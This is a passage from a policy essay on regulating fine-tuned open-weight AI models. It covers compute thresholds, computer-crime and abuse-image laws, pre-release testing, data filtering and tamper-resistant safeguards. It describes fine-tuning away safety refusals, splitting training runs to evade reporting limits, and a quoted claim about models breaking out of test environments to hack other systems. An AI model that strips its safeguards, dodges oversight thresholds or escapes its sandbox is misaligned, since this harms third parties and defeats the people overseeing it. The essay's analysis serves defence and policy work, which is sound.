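The algebra is right, but the simplified law omits the floor in the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a loss of about 1.69 that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent of 0.15 applies only to the loss above that floor. Chinchilla's total loss is about 1.94, so more compute can reduce only the remaining 0.25. Cutting the total by 2 percent means cutting that 0.25 by about 16 percent, which would take roughly three times the compute. So if the 2 percent refers to the whole loss, the same reasoning puts the limit closer to 200 percent than to 15 percent.

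Pistillo and Villalobos also misapply the figure. They write that with a 15 percent line, models developed with 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. But adding 15 percent to such a model's compute brings it only to 1.7 x 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would take 8.5 x 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, more than five times the model's original compute. The smallest model that a 15 percent fine-tune could push over the threshold has 10^26 / 1.15, or about 8.7 x 10^25 FLOP. They may have confused the size of the base model with the size of the fine-tune, since 15 percent of 10^26 is 1.5 x 10^25.

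The mistake doesn't weaken their argument much. They argued that the rule would be practical because fewer than ten developers had models above 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP, and fewer still would have had models above 8.7 x 10^25. They also wanted the rule to spare individuals and small organisations, and they estimated that a fine-tune of 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP would cost about $15 million.

The cut-off produces an odd result near the threshold. If a model trained with 9 x 10^25 FLOP is fine-tuned with another 14 percent, the real total is 1.03 x 10^26, but none of the fine-tuning counts, so the model officially stays below 10^26. A fine-tune of 16 percent counts in full and puts the model over the threshold.

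### California's vetoed bill

Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set thresholds for both compute and cost. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3 x 10^25 FLOP and cost over $10 million. A state agency could have changed these thresholds starting in 2027.

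Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 FLOP cost $7 million in 2024. At that price, 3 x 10^25 FLOP would have cost $21 million, so the cost test would have made no difference. It would have started exempting people once the price of compute fell by a little more than half. A cost test exempts anyone who lacks the money for a large run, but the exemption covers larger runs as chips get cheaper.

For smaller changes, the bill had a second category, the "covered model derivative", which mattered mainly for determining what the original developer was responsible for. It included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 x 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos apply the $10 million test to this last group too. Read literally, that would put a $42 fine-tune of a covered model in neither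 category, although they write elsewhere that any fine-tune below the limit makes a derivative.

The fine-tuning rule applied only if the starting model was already covered. A developer could have trained a model with 9 x 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tuned it with another 9 x 10^25 FLOP, and by Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, the fine-tuning compute would not have counted. Their proposal would have closed this gap.

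The legislature tried to avoid fixed numbers in a May 2024 draft, which also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. The final bill dropped this provision. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether the state should decide which models to regulate based on the amount and cost of computation rather than each system's actual risks.

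### The example under the four rules

The table compares the small fine-tune (6 x 10^19 FLOP) with continued pre-training of the same model on another trillion tokens (6 x 10^23 FLOP). The third column shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach the limit at peak speed.

| Rule | Limit for this model (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Small fine-tune | Trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 | 73 days | Allowed, no report | Banned |
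| European Commission | 2 x 10^24 | 4 years | No provider duties | No provider duties |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 9 x 10^23 | 1.8 years | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| SB 1047 | 3 x 10^25, if the base were covered | 60 years | Outside the bill | Outside the bill |

The small fine-tune is far below every limit. The treaty's limit is about 1,700 times its size, and the other limits are at least 15,000 times its size. Even if the person doing it knew nothing about the base model and had to use the Commission's lower fallback figure, the limit would be more than 500 times the size of the fine-tune.

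Three of the four rules also do not cover the trillion-token run, which is more surprising because that run is a clear case of pre-training under another name. A developer would have to train on more than 1.5 trillion tokens before the compute counted under Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal. Even then, the total would be about 7 x 10^24 FLOP, far below the American threshold. Only the treaty has a limit low enough to stop large-scale retraining of the open models available today. The other rules are meant for companies at the frontier or for determining who is responsible for the paperwork.

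Lowering the limits enough to cover the small fine-tune would bring back the problem of the hospital and the 3D-printing company, since many ordinary commercial fine-tunes use more compute than the small one. A commenter on MIRI's post wrote that if 10^20 FLOP were enough to build a superintelligence, enforcing a limit that low would be very impractical, so any plan should avoid depending on such a limit. The small fine-tune needs less than 10^20 FLOP, and a single H100 could finish it in 17 hours at peak speed.

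### Whether ability follows the share of compute

All the limits are based on the assumption that a modification using little compute changes a model little. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves provide some evidence against this. They plot test scores for three families of fine-tuned models, including Minerva, which Google fine-tuned on mathematics. Each took less than 10 percent of its base model's compute to fine-tune, and they conclude that the effect can be significant, particularly on narrow tasks. They also cite, in a footnote, a report that a training method called UL2R can drastically improve performance with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute. For the example model, 0.1 percent is 6 x 10^21 FLOP, which anyone could use without a report even under the treaty.

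They reply that such cases are exceptions, and that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's general abilities. This is a reasonable defence if the regulator wants to know whether a model now belongs among the most capable ones, but not if the concern is one dangerous skill, because fine-tuning can improve that skill a lot without changing the model's general abilities. The scaling law behind the 15 percent figure has the same limitation, since it predicts error on general text.

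The Commission has more room to respond, because the one-third threshold is only an indication and the test is whether the change is significant. In principle, it could decide that a tiny fine-tune had added a serious risk and made the modifier a provider. But it would first have to find out about the fine-tune, and the modifier could cite the Commission's own FAQ, which treats the one-third threshold as the test.

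Scher and colleagues write that a future method that used fine-tuning compute much more efficiently would be a major risk to their agreement and might arrive with little warning. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Without such restrictions, a limit of 10^23 FLOP would permit larger improvements as methods got better, and the treaty's technical body would have to keep lowering the limit.

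### Adding up repeated changes

A developer who wants to avoid a limit can divide one large modification into several small ones. Pistillo and Villalobos deal with this by counting the small modifications together. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Orrick, the Commission's guidelines leave open whether modifications should be combined in this way. Orrick's lawyers advise modifiers to keep a running total in case the Commission does combine them.

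One company can easily keep a running total, but this is harder when a model passes between unrelated companies. Suppose ten companies modify the example model in turn, each adding 30 percent to the compute of the version it receives. If each company compares its own work only with that version, none crosses the one-third threshold, yet the final model has nearly 14 times the original compute, or about 8 x 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could avoid this by adding up all the modifications and comparing the total with the first model in the chain, but that is cumulative accounting again, with the same problem of missing records.

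Orrick's lawyers infer that the original provider usually remains responsible for the model's compliance when a modification falls below the threshold. But the AI Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the provider what has changed, so they recommend that providers write reporting duties into their contracts. This could work for commercial licences, but not for an open-weight model that anyone can download anonymously.

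The treaty has a similar weakness at a smaller scale. Scher and colleagues set their limit for each run, but they don't specify in their articles on definitions and training whether successive runs on the same weights count as one. If the runs count separately, someone with 16 H100s could train for a week at a time, keeping each run just under the 10^22 FLOP reporting line, and reach about 5 x 10^23 FLOP in a year, five times the post-training limit. The drafters could fix this by adding a sentence, although inspectors would still have to learn that the runs had taken place.

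None of this matters much for the small fine-tune, because someone would have to repeat it about 1,700 times to reach the treaty's limit and 33,000 times to reach the Commission's. If one such job can do harm, adding up the compute of several will not reveal the harm.

### Fixed amounts and shares

A limit set as a share of the original training compute lets people make larger changes to larger models, which are presumably more dangerous to modify. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a one-third limit is 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the example model's total training compute and over 300 times the treaty's post-training limit. The Commission can answer that the extra compute doesn't allow training on more data, since a larger model needs more operations for every token. That is true, but large models also tend to learn more from the same data, so allowing every model the same number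 of tokens doesn't make the risk equal.

A fixed amount has the opposite effect. Under the treaty, a developer could take an old model trained with 10^22 FLOP and add ten times as much compute, which would practically make it a new model. The same 10^23 FLOP would be only 0.1 percent of the compute used to train a 10^26 model. Allowing this seems acceptable if the purpose is to prevent dangerous abilities, because the small model would still be far below the 10^24 cap. A fixed limit would make less sense for the Commission, which mainly wants to know when a model has changed so much that its old documentation no longer describes it. A government with both aims could set both limits and apply whichever was lower.

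*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) proposes choosing which modifications to regulate by the risk they create. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, the paper observes, and some increase the risk unintentionally, because an improvement made for a legitimate purpose also has harmful uses. It would start with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developers, and would regulate modifiers directly only if they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Direct regulation could include requiring tests for new dangerous abilities. The paper also mentions a British measure that does not depend on the amount of compute used. The Crime and Policing Bill, as the government described it in February 2025, would create an offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to produce child sexual abuse material.

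## Punishing harmful use, as computer crime is punished

Governments can allow fine-tuning in general and punish people who do something harmful with the result, or who prepare to. A law against models made to produce child sexual abuse images, for example, works the same way whether the fine-tune took 10^15 FLOP or 10^25, so the authorities don't have to measure training compute. Supporters of this approach mostly oppose training caps. Their closest precedent is computer-crime law, which governments have enforced since the 1980s without monitoring every computer.

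### The case for regulating use

Fine-tuning is common, and most of it is cheap and lawful. Nobody knows how many of the 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face were made for a criminal purpose, but suppose one in a thousand were. A permit system would have to process 80,000 applications to stop 80 people, who would be the least likely to apply. Punishing only harmful use would not burden the other 79,920.

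Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and now runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, has long argued that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the technology. In a 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047, Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if motor makers were liable for the bombs, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. A more recent letter, in The Batch's *Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place, AI Saves Whales*, criticises lobbyists who want "unreasonable types of liability on model trainers if others misuse their models". It draws a comparison with some American states' requirement that anyone who braids hair for money complete hundreds of hours of training. Ng would accept the small risk of braiding spreading lice and not regulate it at all. Ng does take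 seriously the danger that models good at finding software flaws may help attackers before defenders catch up.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model usually can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender runs a legitimate business or a scam. The dangerous part of a scam email is usually the link or attachment, which email filters and browsers can catch regardless of who wrote the text. On this view, fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests removes only a weak protection.

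Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that general-purpose models can do harm in so many ways that the only sure safeguard against misuse is to deny the public full access to them. He says this would leave a few companies and governments with the most powerful technology of the age, which he considers a greater danger than the misuse.

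Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thinks caps and thresholds will fail to do what they are meant to do. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball points out that compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. Raising it doesn't help much, because developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute. Eighteen months after GPT-4 came out, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. People who know the threshold can also work out how to avoid it. If data centres must identify any customer who uses more than a stated amount of compute, a customer can divide the job among several data centres.

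Ball concludes that "policymakers' default assumption should be that they do not control AI", and that trying to control it will drive development underground, as in the war on drugs. Ball argues that governments should instead build the institutions and laws needed to keep order in a world with AI, but doesn't say in the essay what those laws would punish.

Computer-crime law gives some idea of how punishing harmful use could work. Police usually start with a victim, such as a bank customer whose money is gone or a company locked out of its own files, and work back to whoever did it. They don't inspect every laptop for stolen passwords.

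### Doing, supplying and possessing

The central offences in computer-crime law concern what someone does to another person's computer. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, it is a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A basic first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the intruder did it for profit, and deliberately causing serious damage carries up to ten. Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires less. A person commits the offence by making a computer do anything with the intention of getting into programs or data they know they aren't authorised to access, even if the attempt fails. Under either law, an intruder who has a fine-tuned model type the commands is still liable.

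Legislators then added offences for tools. Section 3A, which Parliament added to the Computer Misuse Act in 2006, applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply an "article" intending it to be used in a computer offence, or who supplies one believing it is likely to be used that way. An article can be any program or data in electronic form, which would seem to include model weights. The maximum sentence is two years. Article 7 of the EU's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to have a similar offence for programs "designed or adapted primarily" for attacking information systems. Prosecutors must also prove that the person intended such an attack, because the drafters wanted to protect people who make tools for testing security.

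The American statute prohibits trafficking in passwords, but it has no general offence of making hacking software. Prosecutors therefore have to show that the toolmaker helped with somebody else's crime or agreed to it. Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer, wrote a program for controlling computers remotely and sold it on a forum popular with hackers. He had described it as a cheap product for IT departments, but it could also steal passwords. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and was sentenced to 33 months in prison.

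Computer-crime law mostly does not punish possession. Section 3A covers obtaining a tool to commit an offence with it, but not merely having one. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, provides for criminalising possession with criminal intent but lets members opt out. This caution is practical, because security researchers keep large collections of malware to study.

Suppose someone in Britain carries out the example fine-tune, using worked examples of breaking into networks. If they intend to use the model to break into networks illegally, they have committed the section 3A offence once the run ends. A penetration tester, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, could train an identical model on the same data without committing an offence.

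### The British offence on abuse-image models

For child sexual abuse images, Parliament went further than it had for hacking tools and made it a crime to possess a model made or adapted to create them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. Matching sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so a small adapter file counts as well as a complete model. The maximum sentence is five years.

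It was already illegal to make or possess the images, including those made with AI, but not the models that generated them, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Offenders were training ordinary image models on large amounts of abuse imagery, or on pictures of one particular child, and selling them to one another. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found one anonymous web page with links to models imitating 128 named victims. Before the new offence, police who found such a model on a disk without any images might have been unable to charge its owner.

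The government says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and targets people who optimise a model specifically to create abuse images. The wording mostly supports that, because a general image model is not "made or adapted for use" in creating such images merely because someone could make it do so. The wording is less clear about someone who strips all the safeguards from an image model, without using any abuse imagery, and then publishes it. Thousands of people might download that model for legal purposes and a few to create abuse images. Prosecutors would have to show what it had been adapted for.

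Once prosecutors have shown that a model is an abuse-image generator, most of the burden of proof moves to the person who has it. Someone charged with possession has a defence if they prove either that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect, or that somebody sent it unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. The operator of a website that stores users' files commits no offence if they didn't know about the model and remove it promptly once they find out. These rules matter for a site like Hugging Face, whose staff can't try out every upload.

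Possession offences can also obstruct people trying to prevent the harm. The government explained in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (November 2025) that developers could not test whether their models would produce abuse images, because producing one was a crime even in a test. The Act therefore lets ministers authorise organisations to do such testing, and the authorisation can include possessing the illegal models.

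The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but ministers choose when section 72 comes into force, and the official text still marked it as not in force in late August 2026. At that point, making an image with one of these models could already be a crime, but having the model was not yet an offence under section 72.

### Nudification tools in Britain and the EU

Nudification tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Britain targeted their users first. Since 6 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. An offence for toolmakers followed on 29 June, when section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force. It carries up to three years in prison and applies to anyone who makes, adapts,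 supplies or offers to supply a thing for use in generating such images, but merely having the tool is legal.

Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the toolmaker had made or supplied the tool for this use. They don't have to prove what the toolmaker was thinking. The accused has a defence if they can prove they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool on anyone who hadn't consented.

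The EU's ban on nudification tools has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) explains that providers may not sell or put into service a system whose intended purpose is to make either kind of image. They also may not offer a system that lacks adequate safeguards if it's reasonably foreseeable that people will make such images with it and the result is reproducible. The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including training the model to refuse and filtering its output. A general image generator with working safeguards stays legal, so the law is narrower than "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", as Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered it through Parliament, called it in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

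Deployers, which the AI Act defines as those who use a system under their own authority, break the ban if they use a system to make the images. Providers and deployers both face administrative fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a one-person business that takes in €100,000 a year from nudification could pay at most €7,000. In Britain, the same person could go to prison for three years. By June, only eight member states had chosen the authorities that would enforce the ban, according to ComplexDiscovery.

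| Law | Doing | Making or supplying tools | Possessing tools | Maximum penalty for the tool offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes | Passwords only | No | 1 year (passwords, first offence) |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Yes | Yes | Only obtaining with intent | 2 years |
| EU Directive 2013/40 | Yes | Yes | Only procuring for use | Set nationally, at least 2 years |
| UK abuse-image models | Yes, under older laws | Yes | Yes | 5 years |
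| UK nudification tools | Yes | Yes | No | 3 years |
| EU nudification ban | Use by deployers | Yes | No | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover |

The AI laws are mostly about tools, even though many people who want to regulate use say they would leave the tools alone. Ng objects to punishing whoever trained the original model, and the British offences can be reconciled with that because they mainly punish the person who adapted it. Possession offences are harder to reconcile with Ball's argument. Drug laws are the best-known possession laws, and police enforcing a general ban on having certain model weights would have to search private computers for them. That could drive people underground, as Ball expects a cap to do.

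### How far the comparison with malware holds

Malware and fine-tuned models are both files that one person can make at home and copy without limit. Both can have lawful uses. A program that tries millions of passwords is as useful to a company's security staff as it is to a thief, and courts have dealt with such programs for decades.

They have coped partly because malware's purpose is often clear from its code. An analyst who takes apart a program may find that it evades antivirus software, records keystrokes and sends them to a server abroad, a combination with few innocent explanations. An adapter, by contrast, contains only numbers, 17.5 million of them in the GPT-3 example. An investigator can run the model and see what it does, but a model that helps with intrusion may have been made for penetration testing. Evidence of purpose has to come from other sources, such as the training data,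 messages to customers or the forum where the maker advertised the adapter.

This problem is more serious for some subjects than for others. With abuse-image models, the training data is often illegal in itself, and hardly anybody outside law enforcement and safety testing has a lawful reason to make one. The purpose of a nudification model is nearly as clear. Purpose is much harder to prove for computer intrusion, and harder still in much of biology, because a vaccine laboratory may need a model trained on papers about dangerous viruses. Legislators started with the cases where purpose is easiest to prove, so those laws don't show that they could write one for the abilities that most worry supporters of caps.

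After the example fine-tune, a general model can still translate letters and write recipes, unlike a program written to steal passwords. A defendant under Article 7 of the directive could therefore argue that nobody had designed the model "primarily" for attacks. Prosecutors would reply that the fine-tune was an adaptation with only one purpose. They would probably win that argument if all the fine-tuning data concerned intrusion, but not if intrusion data made up a tenth of an otherwise ordinary collection of programming examples.

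People can also add a forbidden ability without meaning to. The Batch reports an experiment in which Xinyue Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models to expand plot summaries into paragraphs of fiction. The models began reproducing copyrighted books that they had absorbed in pre-training. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had reproduced about 7 percent of the words in the test books in matching runs of five words or more. After training on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models passed 40 percent for 36 of 51 books by other authors. Someone who did this to build a writing assistant would have removed a safeguard without knowing it existed. An offence that depends on intent would rightly not apply to that person, but the altered model would remain in circulation.

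The newest laws deal with this by requiring less proof of intent. Liability under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act depends mostly on what the toolmaker intended or believed. Under the British nudification offence, it depends on what a reasonable person would conclude, and under the EU's ban it can depend on what was foreseeable and whether the safeguards were adequate. Each step makes a conviction or fine easier to obtain but also puts more honest developers at risk. A small company that fine-tunes an image model for fashion retailers now has to consider whether a stranger could use it to undress people in images, and keep a record of what it did to prevent that.

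Another difference is that hacking necessarily involves somebody else's computer, and the owner may notice and call the police. When someone makes abuse images on a home computer and shows them to nobody, there is no such owner to notice, and a child whose photographs went into the model may never find out. Even when victims do report a fake image, anonymity, missing platform data and national borders can hinder the investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

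Computer-crime law also deals mostly with attacks that do limited damage. Thousands of intruders go unpunished every year, and society gets by with backups, insurance and software updates. People who want training caps worry about a fine-tuned model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, where even one unpunished use might do unacceptable harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to put defences downstream still applies to some extent, because laboratories that sell DNA can screen their orders. But the case for acting before anyone uses the model is much stronger for harms of this size than for fake nudes.

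### What counts as deployment

"Deployment" has several meanings in discussions about when to enforce the law. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or test the model. Under that definition, a person who fine-tunes a model and uses it alone has not deployed it, even if the use is harmful.

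The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, who supply a system commercially ("placing on the market") or for first use ("putting into service"), and deployers, who use it. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a man who runs a nudification tool at home on pictures of a colleague probably isn't one. If he built the tool himself, a regulator could argue that he was a provider, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. If he uses the images to blackmail the colleague for money, it is unclear whether that counts as professional activity.

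The ban also applies to AI systems, and the Act's preamble says that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. An anonymous seller who posts only an adapter file might argue that it is not a system. That argument would fail in Britain, where any information in electronic form can be a "thing".

Howard used the distinction between models and systems for a different purpose in a 2024 essay on SB 1047, *What Policy Makers Need to Know About AI*. Releasing a model means publishing its weights, which do nothing until someone runs them, while deploying a system means offering people a working product. Howard wanted lawmakers to regulate deployment but not release, so that developers could keep releasing open-weight models. But a rule limited to products would not cover people who run the released weights privately.

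The tool and possession offences avoid these definitions because they apply before any intrusion takes place. Suppose a man in Britain makes the intrusion fine-tune in order to sell it. He commits an offence under section 3A by making it, and advertising it on a forum is also an offence, even if nobody replies. A buyer who downloads it intending to use it commits an offence too. If the buyer then uses it to break into a hospital's network, that is the basic offence of unauthorised access, and locking the hospital's files carries up to ten years in prison.

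In the United States, nobody would have committed a basic offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act before Thursday, although prosecutors might be able to charge the two men with conspiracy once they had agreed on an attack. If the model were for making child abuse images and section 72 were in force, the seller and buyer would also each be committing an offence for as long as they kept the file.

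A deployment-time penalty could therefore punish something done on any of these days, including Monday, before anyone had used the model or offered it to others. The earlier offences allow police to act before the hospital loses its files, but only if they find out in time. They have a fair chance on Tuesday, because the seller has to advertise where strangers can see. On Monday the only sign is 16 chips running for an evening, and police will often learn about Monday's work only because of what happened on Friday.

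If the man never sells the model or attacks a network, the computer offences may not apply to him. He might, for example, fine-tune it on chemistry and privately ask it how to make a nerve agent. Britain has an offence for this situation in section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which covers possessing any article in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A fine-tuned model could presumably be such an article, but the police would first have to know that he had it.

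## Holding the releaser of a model responsible

Police may never learn that someone has fine-tuned a model at home, but anyone can look up who published the base model. The publisher is usually a company with a known address, a legal department and a training budget of millions of dollars. There are also far fewer such companies than people who modify their models. By the end of 2024, people had made more than 80,000 versions of Llama alone.

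Developers also can't take back a model's weights once they are released. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them as a torrent, a form of file sharing with no central copy to delete. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but people kept sharing them. People who want to regulate release therefore usually also want developers to guard unreleased weights against theft.

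### Testing the worst version first

Safety tests normally examine a model as its developer intends to offer it. Such tests reveal little about a model with open weights, because others can fine-tune away its refusals on the day it is released. The developer can instead make and test a modified version before release. Its staff fine-tune the model to stop refusing, train it further on the best material they can find in a dangerous field, connect it to tools such as a web browser, and measure what it can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before it published the weights in August 2025. If the modified model is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers, or try to remove the dangerous ability and test again.

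The compute for this costs very little. At $42 an attempt, a developer could fine-tune the example model in a hundred different ways for $4,200. Most of the money would go to specialists and trials comparing people working with and without the model.

Developers can judge whether a model is "too dangerous" against a fixed standard, such as whether it would help a novice make a known pathogen, or by how much it adds to what people can already do with other open models. The second test seems fairer, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally good one is free to download, but it allows risk to build up in steps. If each new release is 10 percent more capable than the best open model before it, and regulators accept 10 percent as a small addition, the tenth release will be 2.6 times as capable as the model they started from, without anyone having decided to allow an increase that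 large.

A company might also test the model for two months, while other people will have the weights for years and will find better data and methods. The developer can leave a margin for this, as Heim and Koessler suggest for compute thresholds, but has to guess how large it should be. And a company that tests its own product has a reason not to try too hard.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

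A developer can also try to build a model without the capabilities that fine-tuning might bring back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then checked those with a small language model trained as a classifier. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute.

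If filtering took one percent of the example model's compute, it would use 6 x 10^22 FLOP and cost $42,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, so cost is a poor excuse for not filtering. The real share should be smaller for a large model, because the compute needed for filtering grows with the amount of text and not with the number of parameters.

On proxy questions about biological threats, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and they showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge back in, but the models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times the training that safeguards added after pre-training had withstood, and three times the data in the example fine-tune. This is probably because a model trained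 to refuse still contains the knowledge, so a little training can uncover it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

This result has several limits. The models were small, each pre-trained with about 2 x 10^22 FLOP, and a larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. The tests measured knowledge, not whether anyone could make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied with the question, so they recommend filtering as one defence among several.

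Imperfect filters can also leave much of the targeted knowledge in place. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering pre-training data lowered a model's score on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance.

Filtering training data works better for biology than for computer intrusion. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, though a vaccine laboratory would find it less useful. Breaking into networks takes the same knowledge as running them, so a developer who filtered out everything relevant would end up with a model that is bad at programming.

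Other researchers try to make the finished weights resist change. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had the developer simulate many hostile fine-tunes during training. Roughly, the developer looks for weights that minimise

dangerous ability after a simulated attack + k x loss of ordinary ability

where k sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety. Each round of training fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, checks how dangerous the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next attack achieves less. Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that lasted through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But Qi and colleagues, who re-examined defences of this kind later that year, found that even small changes in the way researchers ran the tests could make a safeguard look much weaker, and warned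 that published results can easily give a false impression of durability. A regulator could reasonably require developers to filter, but it would be premature to approve a release because its weights are supposed to resist tampering.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed three bills that would give the government a say in deciding whether a developer has done enough. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Trahan released a revised version in November. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

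*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who evaluates | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
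| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, partly because evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, so they would begin in June 2028 if Congress passed it today. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Such an order works well against a company that runs a model on its own servers. If the company has already published the weights, the order can stop the company but not the people who downloaded them.

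The treatment of fine-tuned versions is much less settled. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closest to addressing them. It would give the regulator 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial" modification of a model, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Officials would have to choose between a share of compute, a fixed amount and a test of ability, each of which has its own difficulties. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November revision added a federal minimum standard and a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves.

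An approval system like MONITOR's must decide whether a fine-tuned version of an approved model needs separate approval. Requiring it would mean that a hospital that teaches a model its terminology has to apply, along with tens of thousands of others. If separate approval isn't required, the first approval in practice covers every later version, so evaluators ought to test the worst version they can make.

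The available descriptions of the SAFE draft do not support the sharpest complaint, that it would make developers liable for other people's later fine-tunes. Hashim and colleagues write that developers would be liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties", which fits an AI agent that does something nobody asked for. Jacobs had such cases in mind in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement complaining of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". By contrast, when a criminal fine-tunes a model to attack a hospital and it does so, the criminal intended the attack.

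Responsibility for accidents with modified models is harder to assign. Suppose a delivery company fine-tunes an open model to plan its routes, and the model deletes a supplier's records. Whether the original developer has to pay depends on whether the modified model still legally counts as the developer's. Congress could settle this by defining anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting version.

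Earlier proposals dealt with open release more directly. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counted publishing a model's weights as deployment and prohibited it unless the developer took part in a federal testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, allow a company to go to federal court if the government blocked a release, and override state AI laws.

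### Paying for what others make

A duty of care leads to the question of how much care is enough. American courts sometimes use an inequality that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is negligent if they skipped a precaution for which

B < P x L

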